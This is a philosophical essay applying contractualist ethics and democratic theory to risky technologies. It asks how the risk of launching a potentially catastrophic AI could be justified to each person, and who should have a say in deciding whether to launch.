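The patient with two years to live and the person who fears the launch can't both get the decision they want, but whoever decides may still owe each of them a justification. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built contractualism, a theory of right and wrong, on this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it.

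### One complaint at a time

To reject a principle, a person needs a complaint against it, such as that it would leave them badly hurt. But rejecting it is unreasonable if every alternative would do something worse to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that contractualists compare complaints one person at a time. Many people with small complaints can't add them together to outweigh one person's large complaint.

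Fried (2015) retells Scanlon's best-known example in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*. Jones is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. The engineers can free him immediately by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or leave him to suffer for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon says they must free him immediately, even if hundreds of millions of people are watching.

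This method protects small groups that are outvoted. In the earlier example, where ninety people gain one unit each and ten lose eight each, the project passed both an equal vote and a weighted one. Contractualism would normally forbid the project, because losing eight units is a stronger complaint than missing out on a gain of one. But the method can disadvantage large groups. If the choice were between one person losing eight units and a million people losing seven each, it would require sparing the one person.

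A complaint can also be about how a principle treats someone. People can reject a rule that assigns burdens by race, even if a fair lottery would have given them the same burden.

### Before or after the outcome

Jones is certainly in pain, but most dangerous activities only risk hurting someone. Suppose Bob benefits from cars all his life until a driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. Driving looked like a good deal for Bob before the accident, but it turned out to be a terrible one.

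Contractualists disagree about which of these views of Bob's life matters. On the ex ante view, a complaint about a risk weakens as the harm becomes less likely, so a one-in-a-million chance of death gives Bob only a very weak complaint. On the ex post view, the complaint belongs to whoever suffers the harm, and its strength depends only on how bad the harm is.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in 2015 with examples about vaccines. In them, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death.

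| Vaccine | What it does | Each child's prospects beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of their legs | 8 |
| 2 | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health but can't save 1,000 whom the doctors can already name | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

Vaccine 1 is preferable to Vaccine 3 on both views. A child whom Vaccine 3 can't save would lose 8 units by not getting Vaccine 1, while a healthy child would lose only 2 by getting it.

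The ex ante and ex post views give different answers about Vaccines 1 and 2. With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. On the ex post view, that child's complaint rules out Vaccine 2, so the doctors must use Vaccine 1, which paralyses a leg of every child. Frick replies that the doctors should treat each child as they would if that child were their only patient. A parent who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2 (9.99) over Vaccine 1 (8), and every other parent would do the same for their own child. If Ann died, the doctors could still truthfully tell her parents that they had chosen what was best for her on the evidence they had.

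### The trouble with looking back

The ex post view threatens to forbid almost everything. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) imagines a regulation that lets factories expose a million people to a 1 in 500,000 risk of fatal cancer. The regulators expect two deaths, and each victim could object to dying for other people's benefit. But someone who goes to sleep could also miss a call from a telemarketer, who then goes home early and gets struck by lightning. If causing a death is enough to make an act wrong, even going to sleep could turn out to be wrong. The philosopher John Broome called this kind of problem "moral gridlock".

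Scanlon tried to avoid it by allowing useful projects that take adequate precautions. Builders may put up new transmission towers, for example, even though some of them will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried thinks this depends on an untenable distinction between certain and uncertain harm. No harm is certain in advance, since even a loaded gun can misfire. And if 10 million people get a vaccine with a one in a million chance of killing each of them, we should expect about ten deaths, even though the vaccine sounds safe when only the risk to each patient is mentioned.

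Scanlon later conceded in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) that adopting the ex post view might have been a mistake, and he credited an early version of Frick's argument.

### The trouble with looking ahead

The ex ante view is harder to defend once the victim can be identified. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a town that lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Each resident is more likely to be one of the patients than the pedestrian, so speeding is in everyone's interest beforehand. The same is true of a rule against braking for a pedestrian when the delay would kill five patients in the ambulance. But that rule would require the driver to run over someone standing in the road. Kamm accepts the speeding but rejects the rule against braking, because when the driver has to follow it, everyone knows it can't benefit the pedestrian.

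Rüger objects that the ex ante view's verdict can change just because someone hides who the victim would be. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them bulletproof. He makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, injuring those hostages and leaving each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52), so the ex ante view permits letting the person inside die. Rüger thinks this amounts to adding up small injuries to outweigh a death, which contractualists set out to avoid.

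Frick's view can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety equipment that cuts the risk of death for 1,000 others from 3% to 1%. The equipment would save about twenty lives, but each of the 1,000 gains only two percentage points of safety, so on Frick's view the trapped miner has the strongest complaint. Frick admits that this goes too far, and he appeals to other moral principles as well. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post view could do the same.

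Fried sums up the dispute by saying that the ex ante view proves too little and the ex post view too much. If everyone faces roughly the same risks and benefits, the ex ante view gives the same advice as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though by different reasoning. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) also treats the choice between the two views as a basic dilemma for contractualism. Fried's later *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that the ex ante view works only in a small set of artificial cases.

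Morgan-Knapp thinks Fried overlooks cases in which regulators can tell beforehand who will probably lose. He expects that fracking for gas near his home would make his life worse, even if it benefited the country. A cost-benefit analysis could approve it, but under the ex ante view he would have a complaint. But he acknowledges that almost every industry makes somebody worse off, and that he would lose more from a ban on all of them than from fracking.

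The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a similar case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, in which debris from an aeroplane kills an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with modern life. Even before the accident, flying was bad for him on balance, because it put him at risk and he wanted none of its benefits. One reply is that he should judge a broader principle, which lets people live by their own values even if they impose small risks on others. He benefits from that principle because it lets him farm as he likes. The reply works well for aeroplanes, but it is a poor defence of gambling with everyone's lives, because such a gamble could end the farmer's freedom too.

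Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This explains why a person who escapes unhurt might still have a complaint, but it requires deciding how much weight to give harm and risk.

### If everyone dies together

Suppose Vaccine 2 came in a single batch with a 0.1% chance of failing completely. Each child would have the same prospects as before, and the expected number of deaths would still be 1,000. But the risks would now be perfectly correlated, so either all the children would live or all would die.

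On the ex ante view, the single-batch case is no different from the original Vaccine 2. On the ex post view, correlation makes a big difference. With separate risks, some children are practically certain to die while the others benefit, whereas with a single batch there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will have a complaint about a death. If the batch does fail, every child has a complaint, but none of them has died so that another could live.

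A risk of human extinction is like the single batch. It resembles a gamble that each person takes with their own life, except that someone else decides to take it. This removes one objection to the gamble, that it sacrifices some people for others, but it doesn't follow that extinction is more acceptable than scattered deaths. Most people would think it much worse, partly because it also ends everything that later generations might have done. This is hard to explain within contractualism, since people who never exist have no complaint. But Scanlon says the theory covers only what people owe one another, not all of morality.

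The original objection returns when a catastrophe kills only some people. Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence does not separate this case from one in which everyone might die, because a footnote allows the chance of doom to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as one that is certain to kill 1.6 billion people. If survivors live 1,400 years, life expectancy is 1,120 years in both cases. But in the second case, the survivors would owe their long lives to a project that killed a fifth of the world, and each of the dead would have a very strong complaint.

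Comparing complaints one at a time also understates the importance of extinction risk. Someone with a 1% risk of death has a complaint only a hundredth as strong as the trapped miner's. The ex ante view would therefore rescue the miner before removing a 1% risk of extinction, even though that risk means 80 million expected deaths. The ex post view may do little better, because there is a 99% chance that only the miner would have a complaint. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give some weight to the number of people at risk.

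Even if a disaster would kill everyone, the people exposed to it can still object to the size of the risk, their share of the gains and who made the choice.

### Unequal gains and unequal time

Bostrom's simplest model compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years after a successful launch. Suppose only half the world would get the life-extending treatment. Average life expectancy after success would fall to 720 years, but the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. That average can't justify the launch to someone in the half without treatment, who would have 40 years even if it succeeded and for whom any risk would therefore be a loss.

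People also differ in how long they can wait. Suppose launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years for more safety research would cut that to 5%. Suppose too that anyone alive after a successful launch gets the treatment.

| Person | Chance of living ten more years without the treatment | Chance of getting the treatment if the launch is now | Chance of getting it after ten years |
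|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy 20-year-old | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| An 80-year-old | 40% | 80% | 38% |
| A patient with two years to live | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The 80-year-old and the patient have good reason to accept the 20% gamble, while the 20-year-old has good reason to reject it. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old or ill.

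On the ex ante view, the patient has the stronger complaint. Waiting lowers the patient's chance of survival by 80 percentage points, while launching now lowers the 20-year-old's by only 14. The patient's complaint would still be stronger if everyone else in the world were 20, although waiting would then save more than a billion lives on average. The theory is meant to stop majorities from sacrificing individuals, but here it would let one dying person expose everyone else to a much greater risk.

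A contractualist could answer that the patient is asking for a rescue. Scanlon thinks it is wrong not to save someone from a terrible fate if this takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Accepting an extra 15-percentage-point risk of death is a far greater sacrifice. So people who insist on waiting don't wrong the patient, even though the patient has more to lose. This answer seems right, but it relies on a difference between refusing to rescue people and endangering them, and Bostrom's life expectancies leave out that difference.

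Bostrom says in the paper that the calculation does not by itself support any particular policy, and he writes in a post introducing the paper that other important factors would matter in judging the best timing overall. Expected benefit to people alive today is a good reason to take the patient seriously, but it can't show that the launch is justifiable to each of the others, because they differ in how much they stand to gain and how much time they have left.

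### A veto that nobody casts

Reasonable rejection resembles a veto because one person's complaint can defeat a principle that billions of people like. But the veto is hypothetical and works differently from a real one.

A person's complaint counts even if nobody voices it. Jones's would count if he had passed out under the wires, and a baby's counts although the baby can't express it. This is an advantage over a vote or a real veto, which protect only people who can use them or have someone to do it for them.

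A person's actual refusal may also have no effect. The resident who lost one unit from a factory and demanded 301 for signing would have a veto if the law required everyone's agreement, but contractualism would give that resident no power to block the factory once the company offered fair terms. The theory also relies on general principles and reasons people commonly have, so an unusual dislike of a project isn't enough to defeat it.

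Justifying a risk to each person is also different from holding a vote, because if one person has a strong enough complaint, it makes no difference whether 51% or 99% of the others are on the opposite side.

A hypothetical veto leaves someone else to work out what people could accept, as does the hypothetical consent that some writers propose for geoengineering. An AI company could sincerely ask whether anyone could reasonably reject its next launch, decide that nobody could, and go ahead without speaking to anyone outside the company.

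### From a justification to a say

There are several reasons to think that this company owes people more than its own honest answer.

People usually know their own interests better than others do. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated their reluctance to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that life stays valuable in old age. It is also evidence against guessing old people's preferences from their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild might prefer a later launch.

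This is a good argument for asking people but not for giving them power, because a careful survey could have collected the same information from the patients.

People also judge risks differently, and a survey can't settle whose judgment should prevail. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Contractualists can dismiss extreme caution, such as wanting to ban all driving, as unreasonable. But one person might reasonably accept a 5% risk of death for a cure while another reasonably refuses anything above 0.1%, and contractualism doesn't produce a single correct limit for both. Someone therefore has to choose the limit, and it shouldn't be a developer who stands to profit from a high one.

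The developer may also control the evidence. In one of Frick's cases, a vaccine won't work for some children, and only a very expensive test could reveal which ones. Frick thinks doctors may give the vaccine to everyone if they have spent as much on testing as anyone could justifiably expect of them. The parents and the company paying for the test may disagree about how much that is. If a complaint is weak because nobody knows who will die, a company has a reason not to find out. People at risk therefore need some way to demand better tests.

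Finally, people object to having others decide for them, even when the decision is a good one. The philosopher Andrew Williams imagines officials who have to remove hazardous waste from a city. If they warn the public, most people will stay indoors, but some will go out to look and damage their lungs. If the officials do the work secretly, fewer people will be harmed, but those who are will have had no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists say the officials should give the warning. People have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, and to reject a principle that lets officials hide information because they think the public can't handle it.

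That conclusion doesn't easily apply to extinction. A warning gives each resident control over their own exposure, but nobody can escape a superintelligence by staying indoors. The complaint about disrespect still applies. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* describes Kumar's account of wronging, on which one person wrongs another by not treating them as someone to whom they owe a justification. This explains how the taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking wrongs the passengers even if everyone lands safely.

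A defender of the company could say that it did treat people as owed a justification, because it worked one out. The best response may be to apply Scanlon's test to the question of who decides. The people exposed could reasonably reject a principle that lets anyone able to build a dangerous technology judge alone whether the risk is justified, because it would leave them unprotected if the builder is wrong. The builder would have a much weaker complaint about having to answer to someone else, which would usually cause it some delay and expense.

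This argument rules out leaving the decision to the builder, but it doesn't prove that everyone exposed must have a say, because the builder could answer to a careful regulator who never asked the public. Objecting to that arrangement, as with the regulated dam, requires another premise, such as the one about domination.

Hansson makes influence part of the test for an acceptable risk. In a 2013 version that Morgan-Knapp quotes, the practice must still work to the exposed person's advantage. The person must also have as much influence over the risk as everyone similarly exposed can have without losing the benefits that justify it. Giving 8 billion people a veto over AI would probably lose those benefits, so the condition requires less than a veto. But it requires more influence than most people exposed to frontier AI have now, since they could be given some without anyone missing out on a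 cure.

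## Which form does democratic theory support for risks no one can escape?

Hansson's condition requires people to have influence but does not specify what kind. Democratic theorists give different answers because they disagree about why people should have a say.

### What a say is for

One view is that having a say protects people's interests, so people should have more influence the more they stand to lose. Warren calls such claims equities in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), in contrast to equalities such as the right to vote. For example, hospitals give cancer treatment only to people with cancer, and healthy people have no complaint about that.

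Even if interests are all that matters, it may not be enough for officials to look after them. Zimmermann (2018), in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle*, gives three reasons why excluding people harms them even if officials have treated them well so far. They can't make officials keep considering their interests, exclusion marks them as lower in status, and officials make worse decisions without hearing from them. The remedy needn't be a vote, because strikes and boycotts sometimes protect people better. An AI company's engineers could refuse to train a dangerous model, but a farmer in Vanuatu who has never worked for the company or bought anything from it can't strike or boycott.

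Goodin defends equal votes even when stakes differ, because representatives decide many matters and people with little at stake in one usually have more at stake in another. This reasoning fails for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and would fail for a world body that dealt only with AI. Equal votes would suit a decision about extinction, where nearly everyone has the same amount to lose, but not one about a model that might put half of one country's clerks out of work.

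Other theorists value democracy because it makes people equals. *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) argues that the case for democracy rests on the concern that nobody should stand above anyone else, rather than on giving people what they want or making them self-governing. Someone with a permanent veto would stand above the others, even if they used it well.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. People disagree about which policies do that, but they can all see that each of them has one vote. He argues that equal votes are especially suitable in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks many modern states are common worlds, because so much depends on their shared laws, courts and schools.

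The farmer in Vanuatu and an engineer in California don't share those institutions. But a decision that risks extinction connects all their interests, which is a reason to give them equal votes on it. Christiano makes the weaker claim that foreigners should have some say in what happens in the United States, for now through negotiation between governments.

He also thinks democracy loses its authority over a minority that almost never wins a vote, and he proposes giving such a group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. Autonomy works for schools, which a minority can run for itself, but not for an atmosphere it shares with everyone else. That leaves only consultation for inescapable risks, and the majority can still go ahead after consulting. People who care about equality therefore have a reason to want stronger protection for the minority.

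Pettit and others who want to prevent domination favor contestation backed by a power to stop the project. Deliberative theorists such as Lafont want decision-makers to give reasons and let the losing side reopen the argument. The table shows which forms fit each purpose, though individual theorists differ.

| Purpose of a say | Consultation | Vote | Veto | Right to contest | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
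| Protecting interests | Useful for the information it brings | Weighted by stakes | Only if nothing else protects a vital interest | Yes, where it protects people better than a vote | Enough if money makes good the loss |
| Equality | Too little alone | Equal | No standing veto | To protect equal rights, if reviewers are reliable | No substitute for equal standing |
| Preventing domination | Too little alone | Useful, but a majority can dominate too | Risky, because its holder could dominate others | Central, with a power to stop the project | No substitute for control |
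| Public reasoning | Needed, with answers | After discussion | Not without reasons | Central, to reopen the argument | No substitute for reasons |

A deadly and inescapable risk changes some of these entries. Everyone's stakes are nearly equal, so the first two rows both support the vote. Money can't make up for the loss, so compensation doesn't even protect people's interests. Nobody can contest a decision after extinction, so any challenge has to come before the irreversible step.

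### Complaints that money doesn't answer

The political theorist Sean Gray, Fung's co-editor, thinks that theories based on a decision's effects miss part of what people object to. Suppose the United States passes a law letting factories pump heavy pollution into Canada, then decides not to put it into effect. No Canadian has suffered, but Gray thinks Canadians can still complain of domination, because the United States could change its mind whenever it liked. Domination comes in degrees, so some relationships call for more protection than others.

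Gray's other complaint is usurpation, the political theorist Patchen Markell's term for displacing someone's judgment on a matter that is wholly or partly theirs to decide. A technocrat who follows every rule and always does what is best for the public dominates nobody, because her decisions are never arbitrary. But she still usurps people's judgment if nobody asked them whether she should decide, even though they might have chosen her. Gray thinks only a full and equal share in the decision can answer this complaint, and that people's claim to that share is even stronger when they have no realistic way to leave.

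Compensation does not resolve either complaint. If the United States allowed the pollution and paid every Canadian more than the damage cost them, it could still stop paying the next year, and Canadians would have had no say in what air they breathe.

An AI company less clearly usurps anyone's judgment. Gray's examples include companies that ignore the communities around them, but he explains the wrong as making people sustain arrangements they had no part in shaping. The farmer in Vanuatu lives under a risk but does nothing to sustain it. The company does dominate the farmer, which supports a right to contest its decisions. The charge of usurpation fits better when a developer says humanity should take the gamble, because it is then deciding on humanity's behalf. If that is right, Gray's theory supports an equal vote as well.

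### What is at stake before who decides

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any one principle can settle who gets a say. She distinguishes who should decide from how they should decide and what they should decide. Lecturers, for example, set the exams for their own courses because this usually produces the fairest exams. They should consider what their students have learned, but the students don't vote on the questions. In such cases, people's interests should affect how the decision is made but don't determine who makes it.

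Valentini therefore thinks we should ask which values are at stake before asking which arrangement is most democratic. Democracy is good where it serves values such as equality, peace and respect for rights. In an epidemic, for example, acting within days may matter most, because thousands of people could die while a health agency waited for a vote.

Her own experience poses a problem for the view that inescapability alone determines who should have a say. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she couldn't vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, even though she could escape Brexit, and later moved to Germany, but doubted that anyone anywhere could escape Donald Trump's presidency.

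Part of her explanation is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while an American election open to everyone it affected would be unworkable. She also felt that Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there.

One person's reaction is weak evidence, and someone on a low-lying island worried about American climate policy might feel differently. Her point about feasibility matters more. It is a good reason not to hold American elections worldwide, but a review open to foreigners or an international vote on one dangerous step would be much easier to arrange.

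Starting from what is at stake doesn't justify letting a developer decide alone, either. Lecturers can set exams on their own partly because they have little to gain from a bad one, but a developer may profit greatly from a launch that is bad for everyone else. A promise to consider other people's interests is therefore not enough.

### A limit instead of a wider vote

The philosopher Ben Saunders would instead protect outsiders from a group's harmful decisions by limiting what the group may do, which doesn't require giving outsiders a vote.

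Suppose a town of 100 people wants to dump poison in a river from which 20 people downstream drink. If the 20 get votes, they can still lose by 100 to 20, and the town can say that it included them. If a rule forbids the dumping, they are safe without voting. The town also keeps control of its own schools and parks, which it might have to share if the 20 became full members. In this case, a vote is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect the people downstream.

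Supporters of wider votes accept some limits too. Goodin thinks there are things that no government at any level should be allowed to do. Christiano argues that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, even if it only bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If a majority has no authority to take away that person's vote, it presumably has no authority to risk their life just because it wants to.

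Some risks might be beyond any majority's authority to impose. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, launching an AI model with a 1% chance of causing it would be wrong even if 7 billion of the world's 8 billion people voted for the launch. Holding the vote could make matters worse, because the developer could claim the world's permission.

A limit has to account for the dangers of doing nothing, though. Suppose a new system for making vaccines has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe but would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that disease causes one. A rule against imposing any risk above 1 in 10,000 would forbid the system and leave everyone facing five times as much risk as they would with it.

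### Who would set the limit?

Almost everyone agrees that a town may not poison its neighbours, but people disagree about whether the highest acceptable chance of extinction is zero, 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. Somebody has to set that limit, which again raises the question of who gets a say.

Judges could choose, but Christiano thinks the case for letting them overrule a legislature depends on their record of reliably striking down laws that violate equality and leaving other laws alone. He isn't sure that American judges have such a record. Judges could not build one for extinction, because nobody would survive a fatal mistake to count it. Christiano also doubts in general that giving power to an even smaller minority reliably protects people from a majority.

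A world vote might work better for setting a general limit on risk than for judging each launch. Voters wouldn't know exactly which future projects the limit would stop, so they would have less reason to favor their own country's companies. Suppose 20% of voters want a limit of zero, 35% want 1 in a million, 30% want 1 in 10,000 and 15% want 1 in 100. If everyone prefers limits closer to their own, 1 in a million beats each of the others in a two-way vote, including zero by 80 to 20 and 1 in 10,000 by 55 to 45.

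This gives a definite answer without letting the most cautious or the most reckless voters choose it. But the 20% who wanted no risk still lose. Someone also has to estimate the risk of each project, and an optimistic estimate could make a strict limit useless.

### Combining the forms

Because each form fails in some way, a sensible design would use different forms at different stages. Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that nobody could recall, and has to follow this procedure:

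1. The company publishes its safety evidence. Anyone in the world can comment, and the company has to answer substantive comments.
2. Any government, or any association with enough members, can ask an independent panel for a review. The panel can suspend the release for up to a year, and can forbid it if the risk is above the limit.
3. If the panel allows the release, it still needs three quarters of the votes in an assembly of governments, which have votes in proportion to their populations.

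The third stage applies only to the irreversible step, so a simple majority can still decide about research and small trials.

Vanuatu would have about 0.004% of the votes, so the third stage would give it almost no power. The second stage would help it much more, because Vanuatu could start a review by itself. China and India together have roughly 35% of the world's people, so their governments could jointly block a release, though neither could do so alone.

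The assembly could instead divide the world into five regions and give each a veto. Suppose each region independently has a 10% chance of refusing a safe release and a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous one.

| Rule | Dangerous releases that go ahead | Safe releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One region can block | 0.2% | 59% |
| Two regions must refuse | 3% | 92% |

When safe and dangerous releases are equally common, the stricter rule is better only if wrongly allowing a release is more than about 12 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. A release that would kill everyone easily meets that condition. But these figures are based on the assumption that regions refuse only because they think a release is dangerous. A region that could block a release alone might also refuse to get money.

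Theorists could still dispute the procedure. A three-quarters rule gives "no" votes more weight than "yes" votes, which is hard to reconcile with equality, although limiting the rule to one irreversible step makes it easier to accept. To prevent domination, the company must have no power to choose the panel. Deliberative theorists demand reasons for decisions, so the panel and the assembly should publish theirs and rehear the case if new evidence appears before the release.

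The hardest practical problem may be deciding which step is irreversible. If hospitals and power stations already depend on a model, switching it off could kill people too, and there might be no three-quarters majority for either keeping it running or switching it off. The procedure therefore works best before anyone depends on the model.

### Objections to a shared power to block

Christiano's account partly supports the objection that another layer of votes is unnecessary because elected governments already speak for their people. On his account, citizens have a kind of say in other countries' decisions when their government negotiates for them, provided that the governments are really representative and negotiators don't take unfair advantage of one another. Many governments aren't representative, and Vanuatu has little to offer the United States in exchange for a change of policy. The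 objection is a better argument for letting governments cast the votes in the assembly than for having no assembly.

Rivals could misuse a power to block. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B in building advanced AI. B could cite safety to vote against A's release, then use the delay to catch up. One remedy is to make every refusal cover all models that are at least as dangerous, so that B would also block any such model of its own. That works only if inspectors can find out what B is building. Without inspections, A would have good reason not to join the arrangement.

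A deeper objection is that no majority can accept death on behalf of a minority, just as two passengers in the taxi could not accept the jump for the third. Requiring a larger majority reduces the number of dissenters, but the objection still holds for those who remain.

Christiano's idea of visible equality suggests a partial reply. A majority openly treats a few people as less important when it puts a grave danger on them, but not when it takes the same risk itself. The panel should therefore forbid a release that concentrates the danger on a minority, whatever the vote. When everyone shares the danger, dissenters can still object that other people are gambling with their lives. The voting rule doesn't answer that objection, although a stricter cap on the risk would make it less serious.

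Giving the most cautious people control also has drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, mention a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year, and a refusal delays it by two years. Two million people die whom the system would have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of killing all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 4,000. A 40-year delay would have to reduce that chance by more than 1 in 200. Refusals should therefore expire after a year or two, so that anyone who wants to renew them has to show that waiting is still making the launch safer. However, an expiry date helps a rich company that can keep applying until its opponents run out of money.

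### Is democracy suited to existential risk?

All these designs are based on the view that ordinary people or their representatives should have power over such decisions. Cremer and Kemp, who study risks to humanity's survival, agree and write that "Choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour." They argue that humanity's survival is a joint project, so excluding anyone's views needs a compelling justification. They also expect groups with diverse ways of thinking to make better judgments than groups of similar experts. Voters are also a safeguard against extreme plans, because they are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them.

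The safeguard matters because fear of a catastrophe can concentrate power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's security powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war helped justify letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments could use more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may have more of these powers and also handle disasters badly.

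Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, are less confident in democracy. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights, including one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons point out that these people also wouldn't know which generation they belonged to, so they would want earlier generations to have guarded against extinction.

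Democracies may be bad at managing catastrophic risks. Most voters know little about complicated risks and have little reason to learn, since one vote rarely changes the result. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters will see soon. Porter and Gibbons conclude that Rawls's choosers have a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They would allow experiments with other systems that protect all the other basic liberties, such as giving better-informed people more power or choosing legislators by lot.

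Porter and Gibbons compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. Someone who has no time to inspect the other horses still has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. But they don't deny that today's democracies do better than today's authoritarian governments, so they must hope that some untried system would outperform them both. Christiano cites growing evidence that strong democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states and weaker democracies do. An experiment with unequal votes might also be hard to end, because the people who gained power could refuse to give it back.

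Porter and Gibbons have a better argument about voters' competence. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. Porter and Gibbons think voters' chance of being right is probably below one half on many important issues, including existential risk.

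One reply is that a constitution could add courts and supermajority rules without giving up equal votes. Porter and Gibbons answer that democracies already have many such rules and still do next to nothing about existential risk. This is a fair criticism of relying on existing rules, but a weaker objection to a rule written for one dangerous step, because most existing rules were meant to protect rights or slow down ordinary laws.

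The two sides partly agree. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate about risks, and Porter and Gibbons suspect that randomly chosen bodies with expert advice would counter voters' ignorance better than the other reforms they consider. Part of the dispute is over the definition of democracy. Porter and Gibbons define it as equal and universal suffrage, so they count a government chosen entirely by lot as undemocratic. Cremer and Kemp use Landemore's broader definition, which can include such a government.

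They still disagree about whether to screen assembly members. Porter and Gibbons think an assembly might do better without its most ignorant and irrational members. But whoever writes the screening test could exclude people for their views about risk, perhaps by treating great caution as a sign of ignorance.

Even Porter and Gibbons's argument does not support letting a company decide alone. They would allow unequal political power only if it benefited the people who had less of it and left their other basic liberties secure. An AI company that launches a dangerous model on its own judgment has not assured those people that it meets these conditions.
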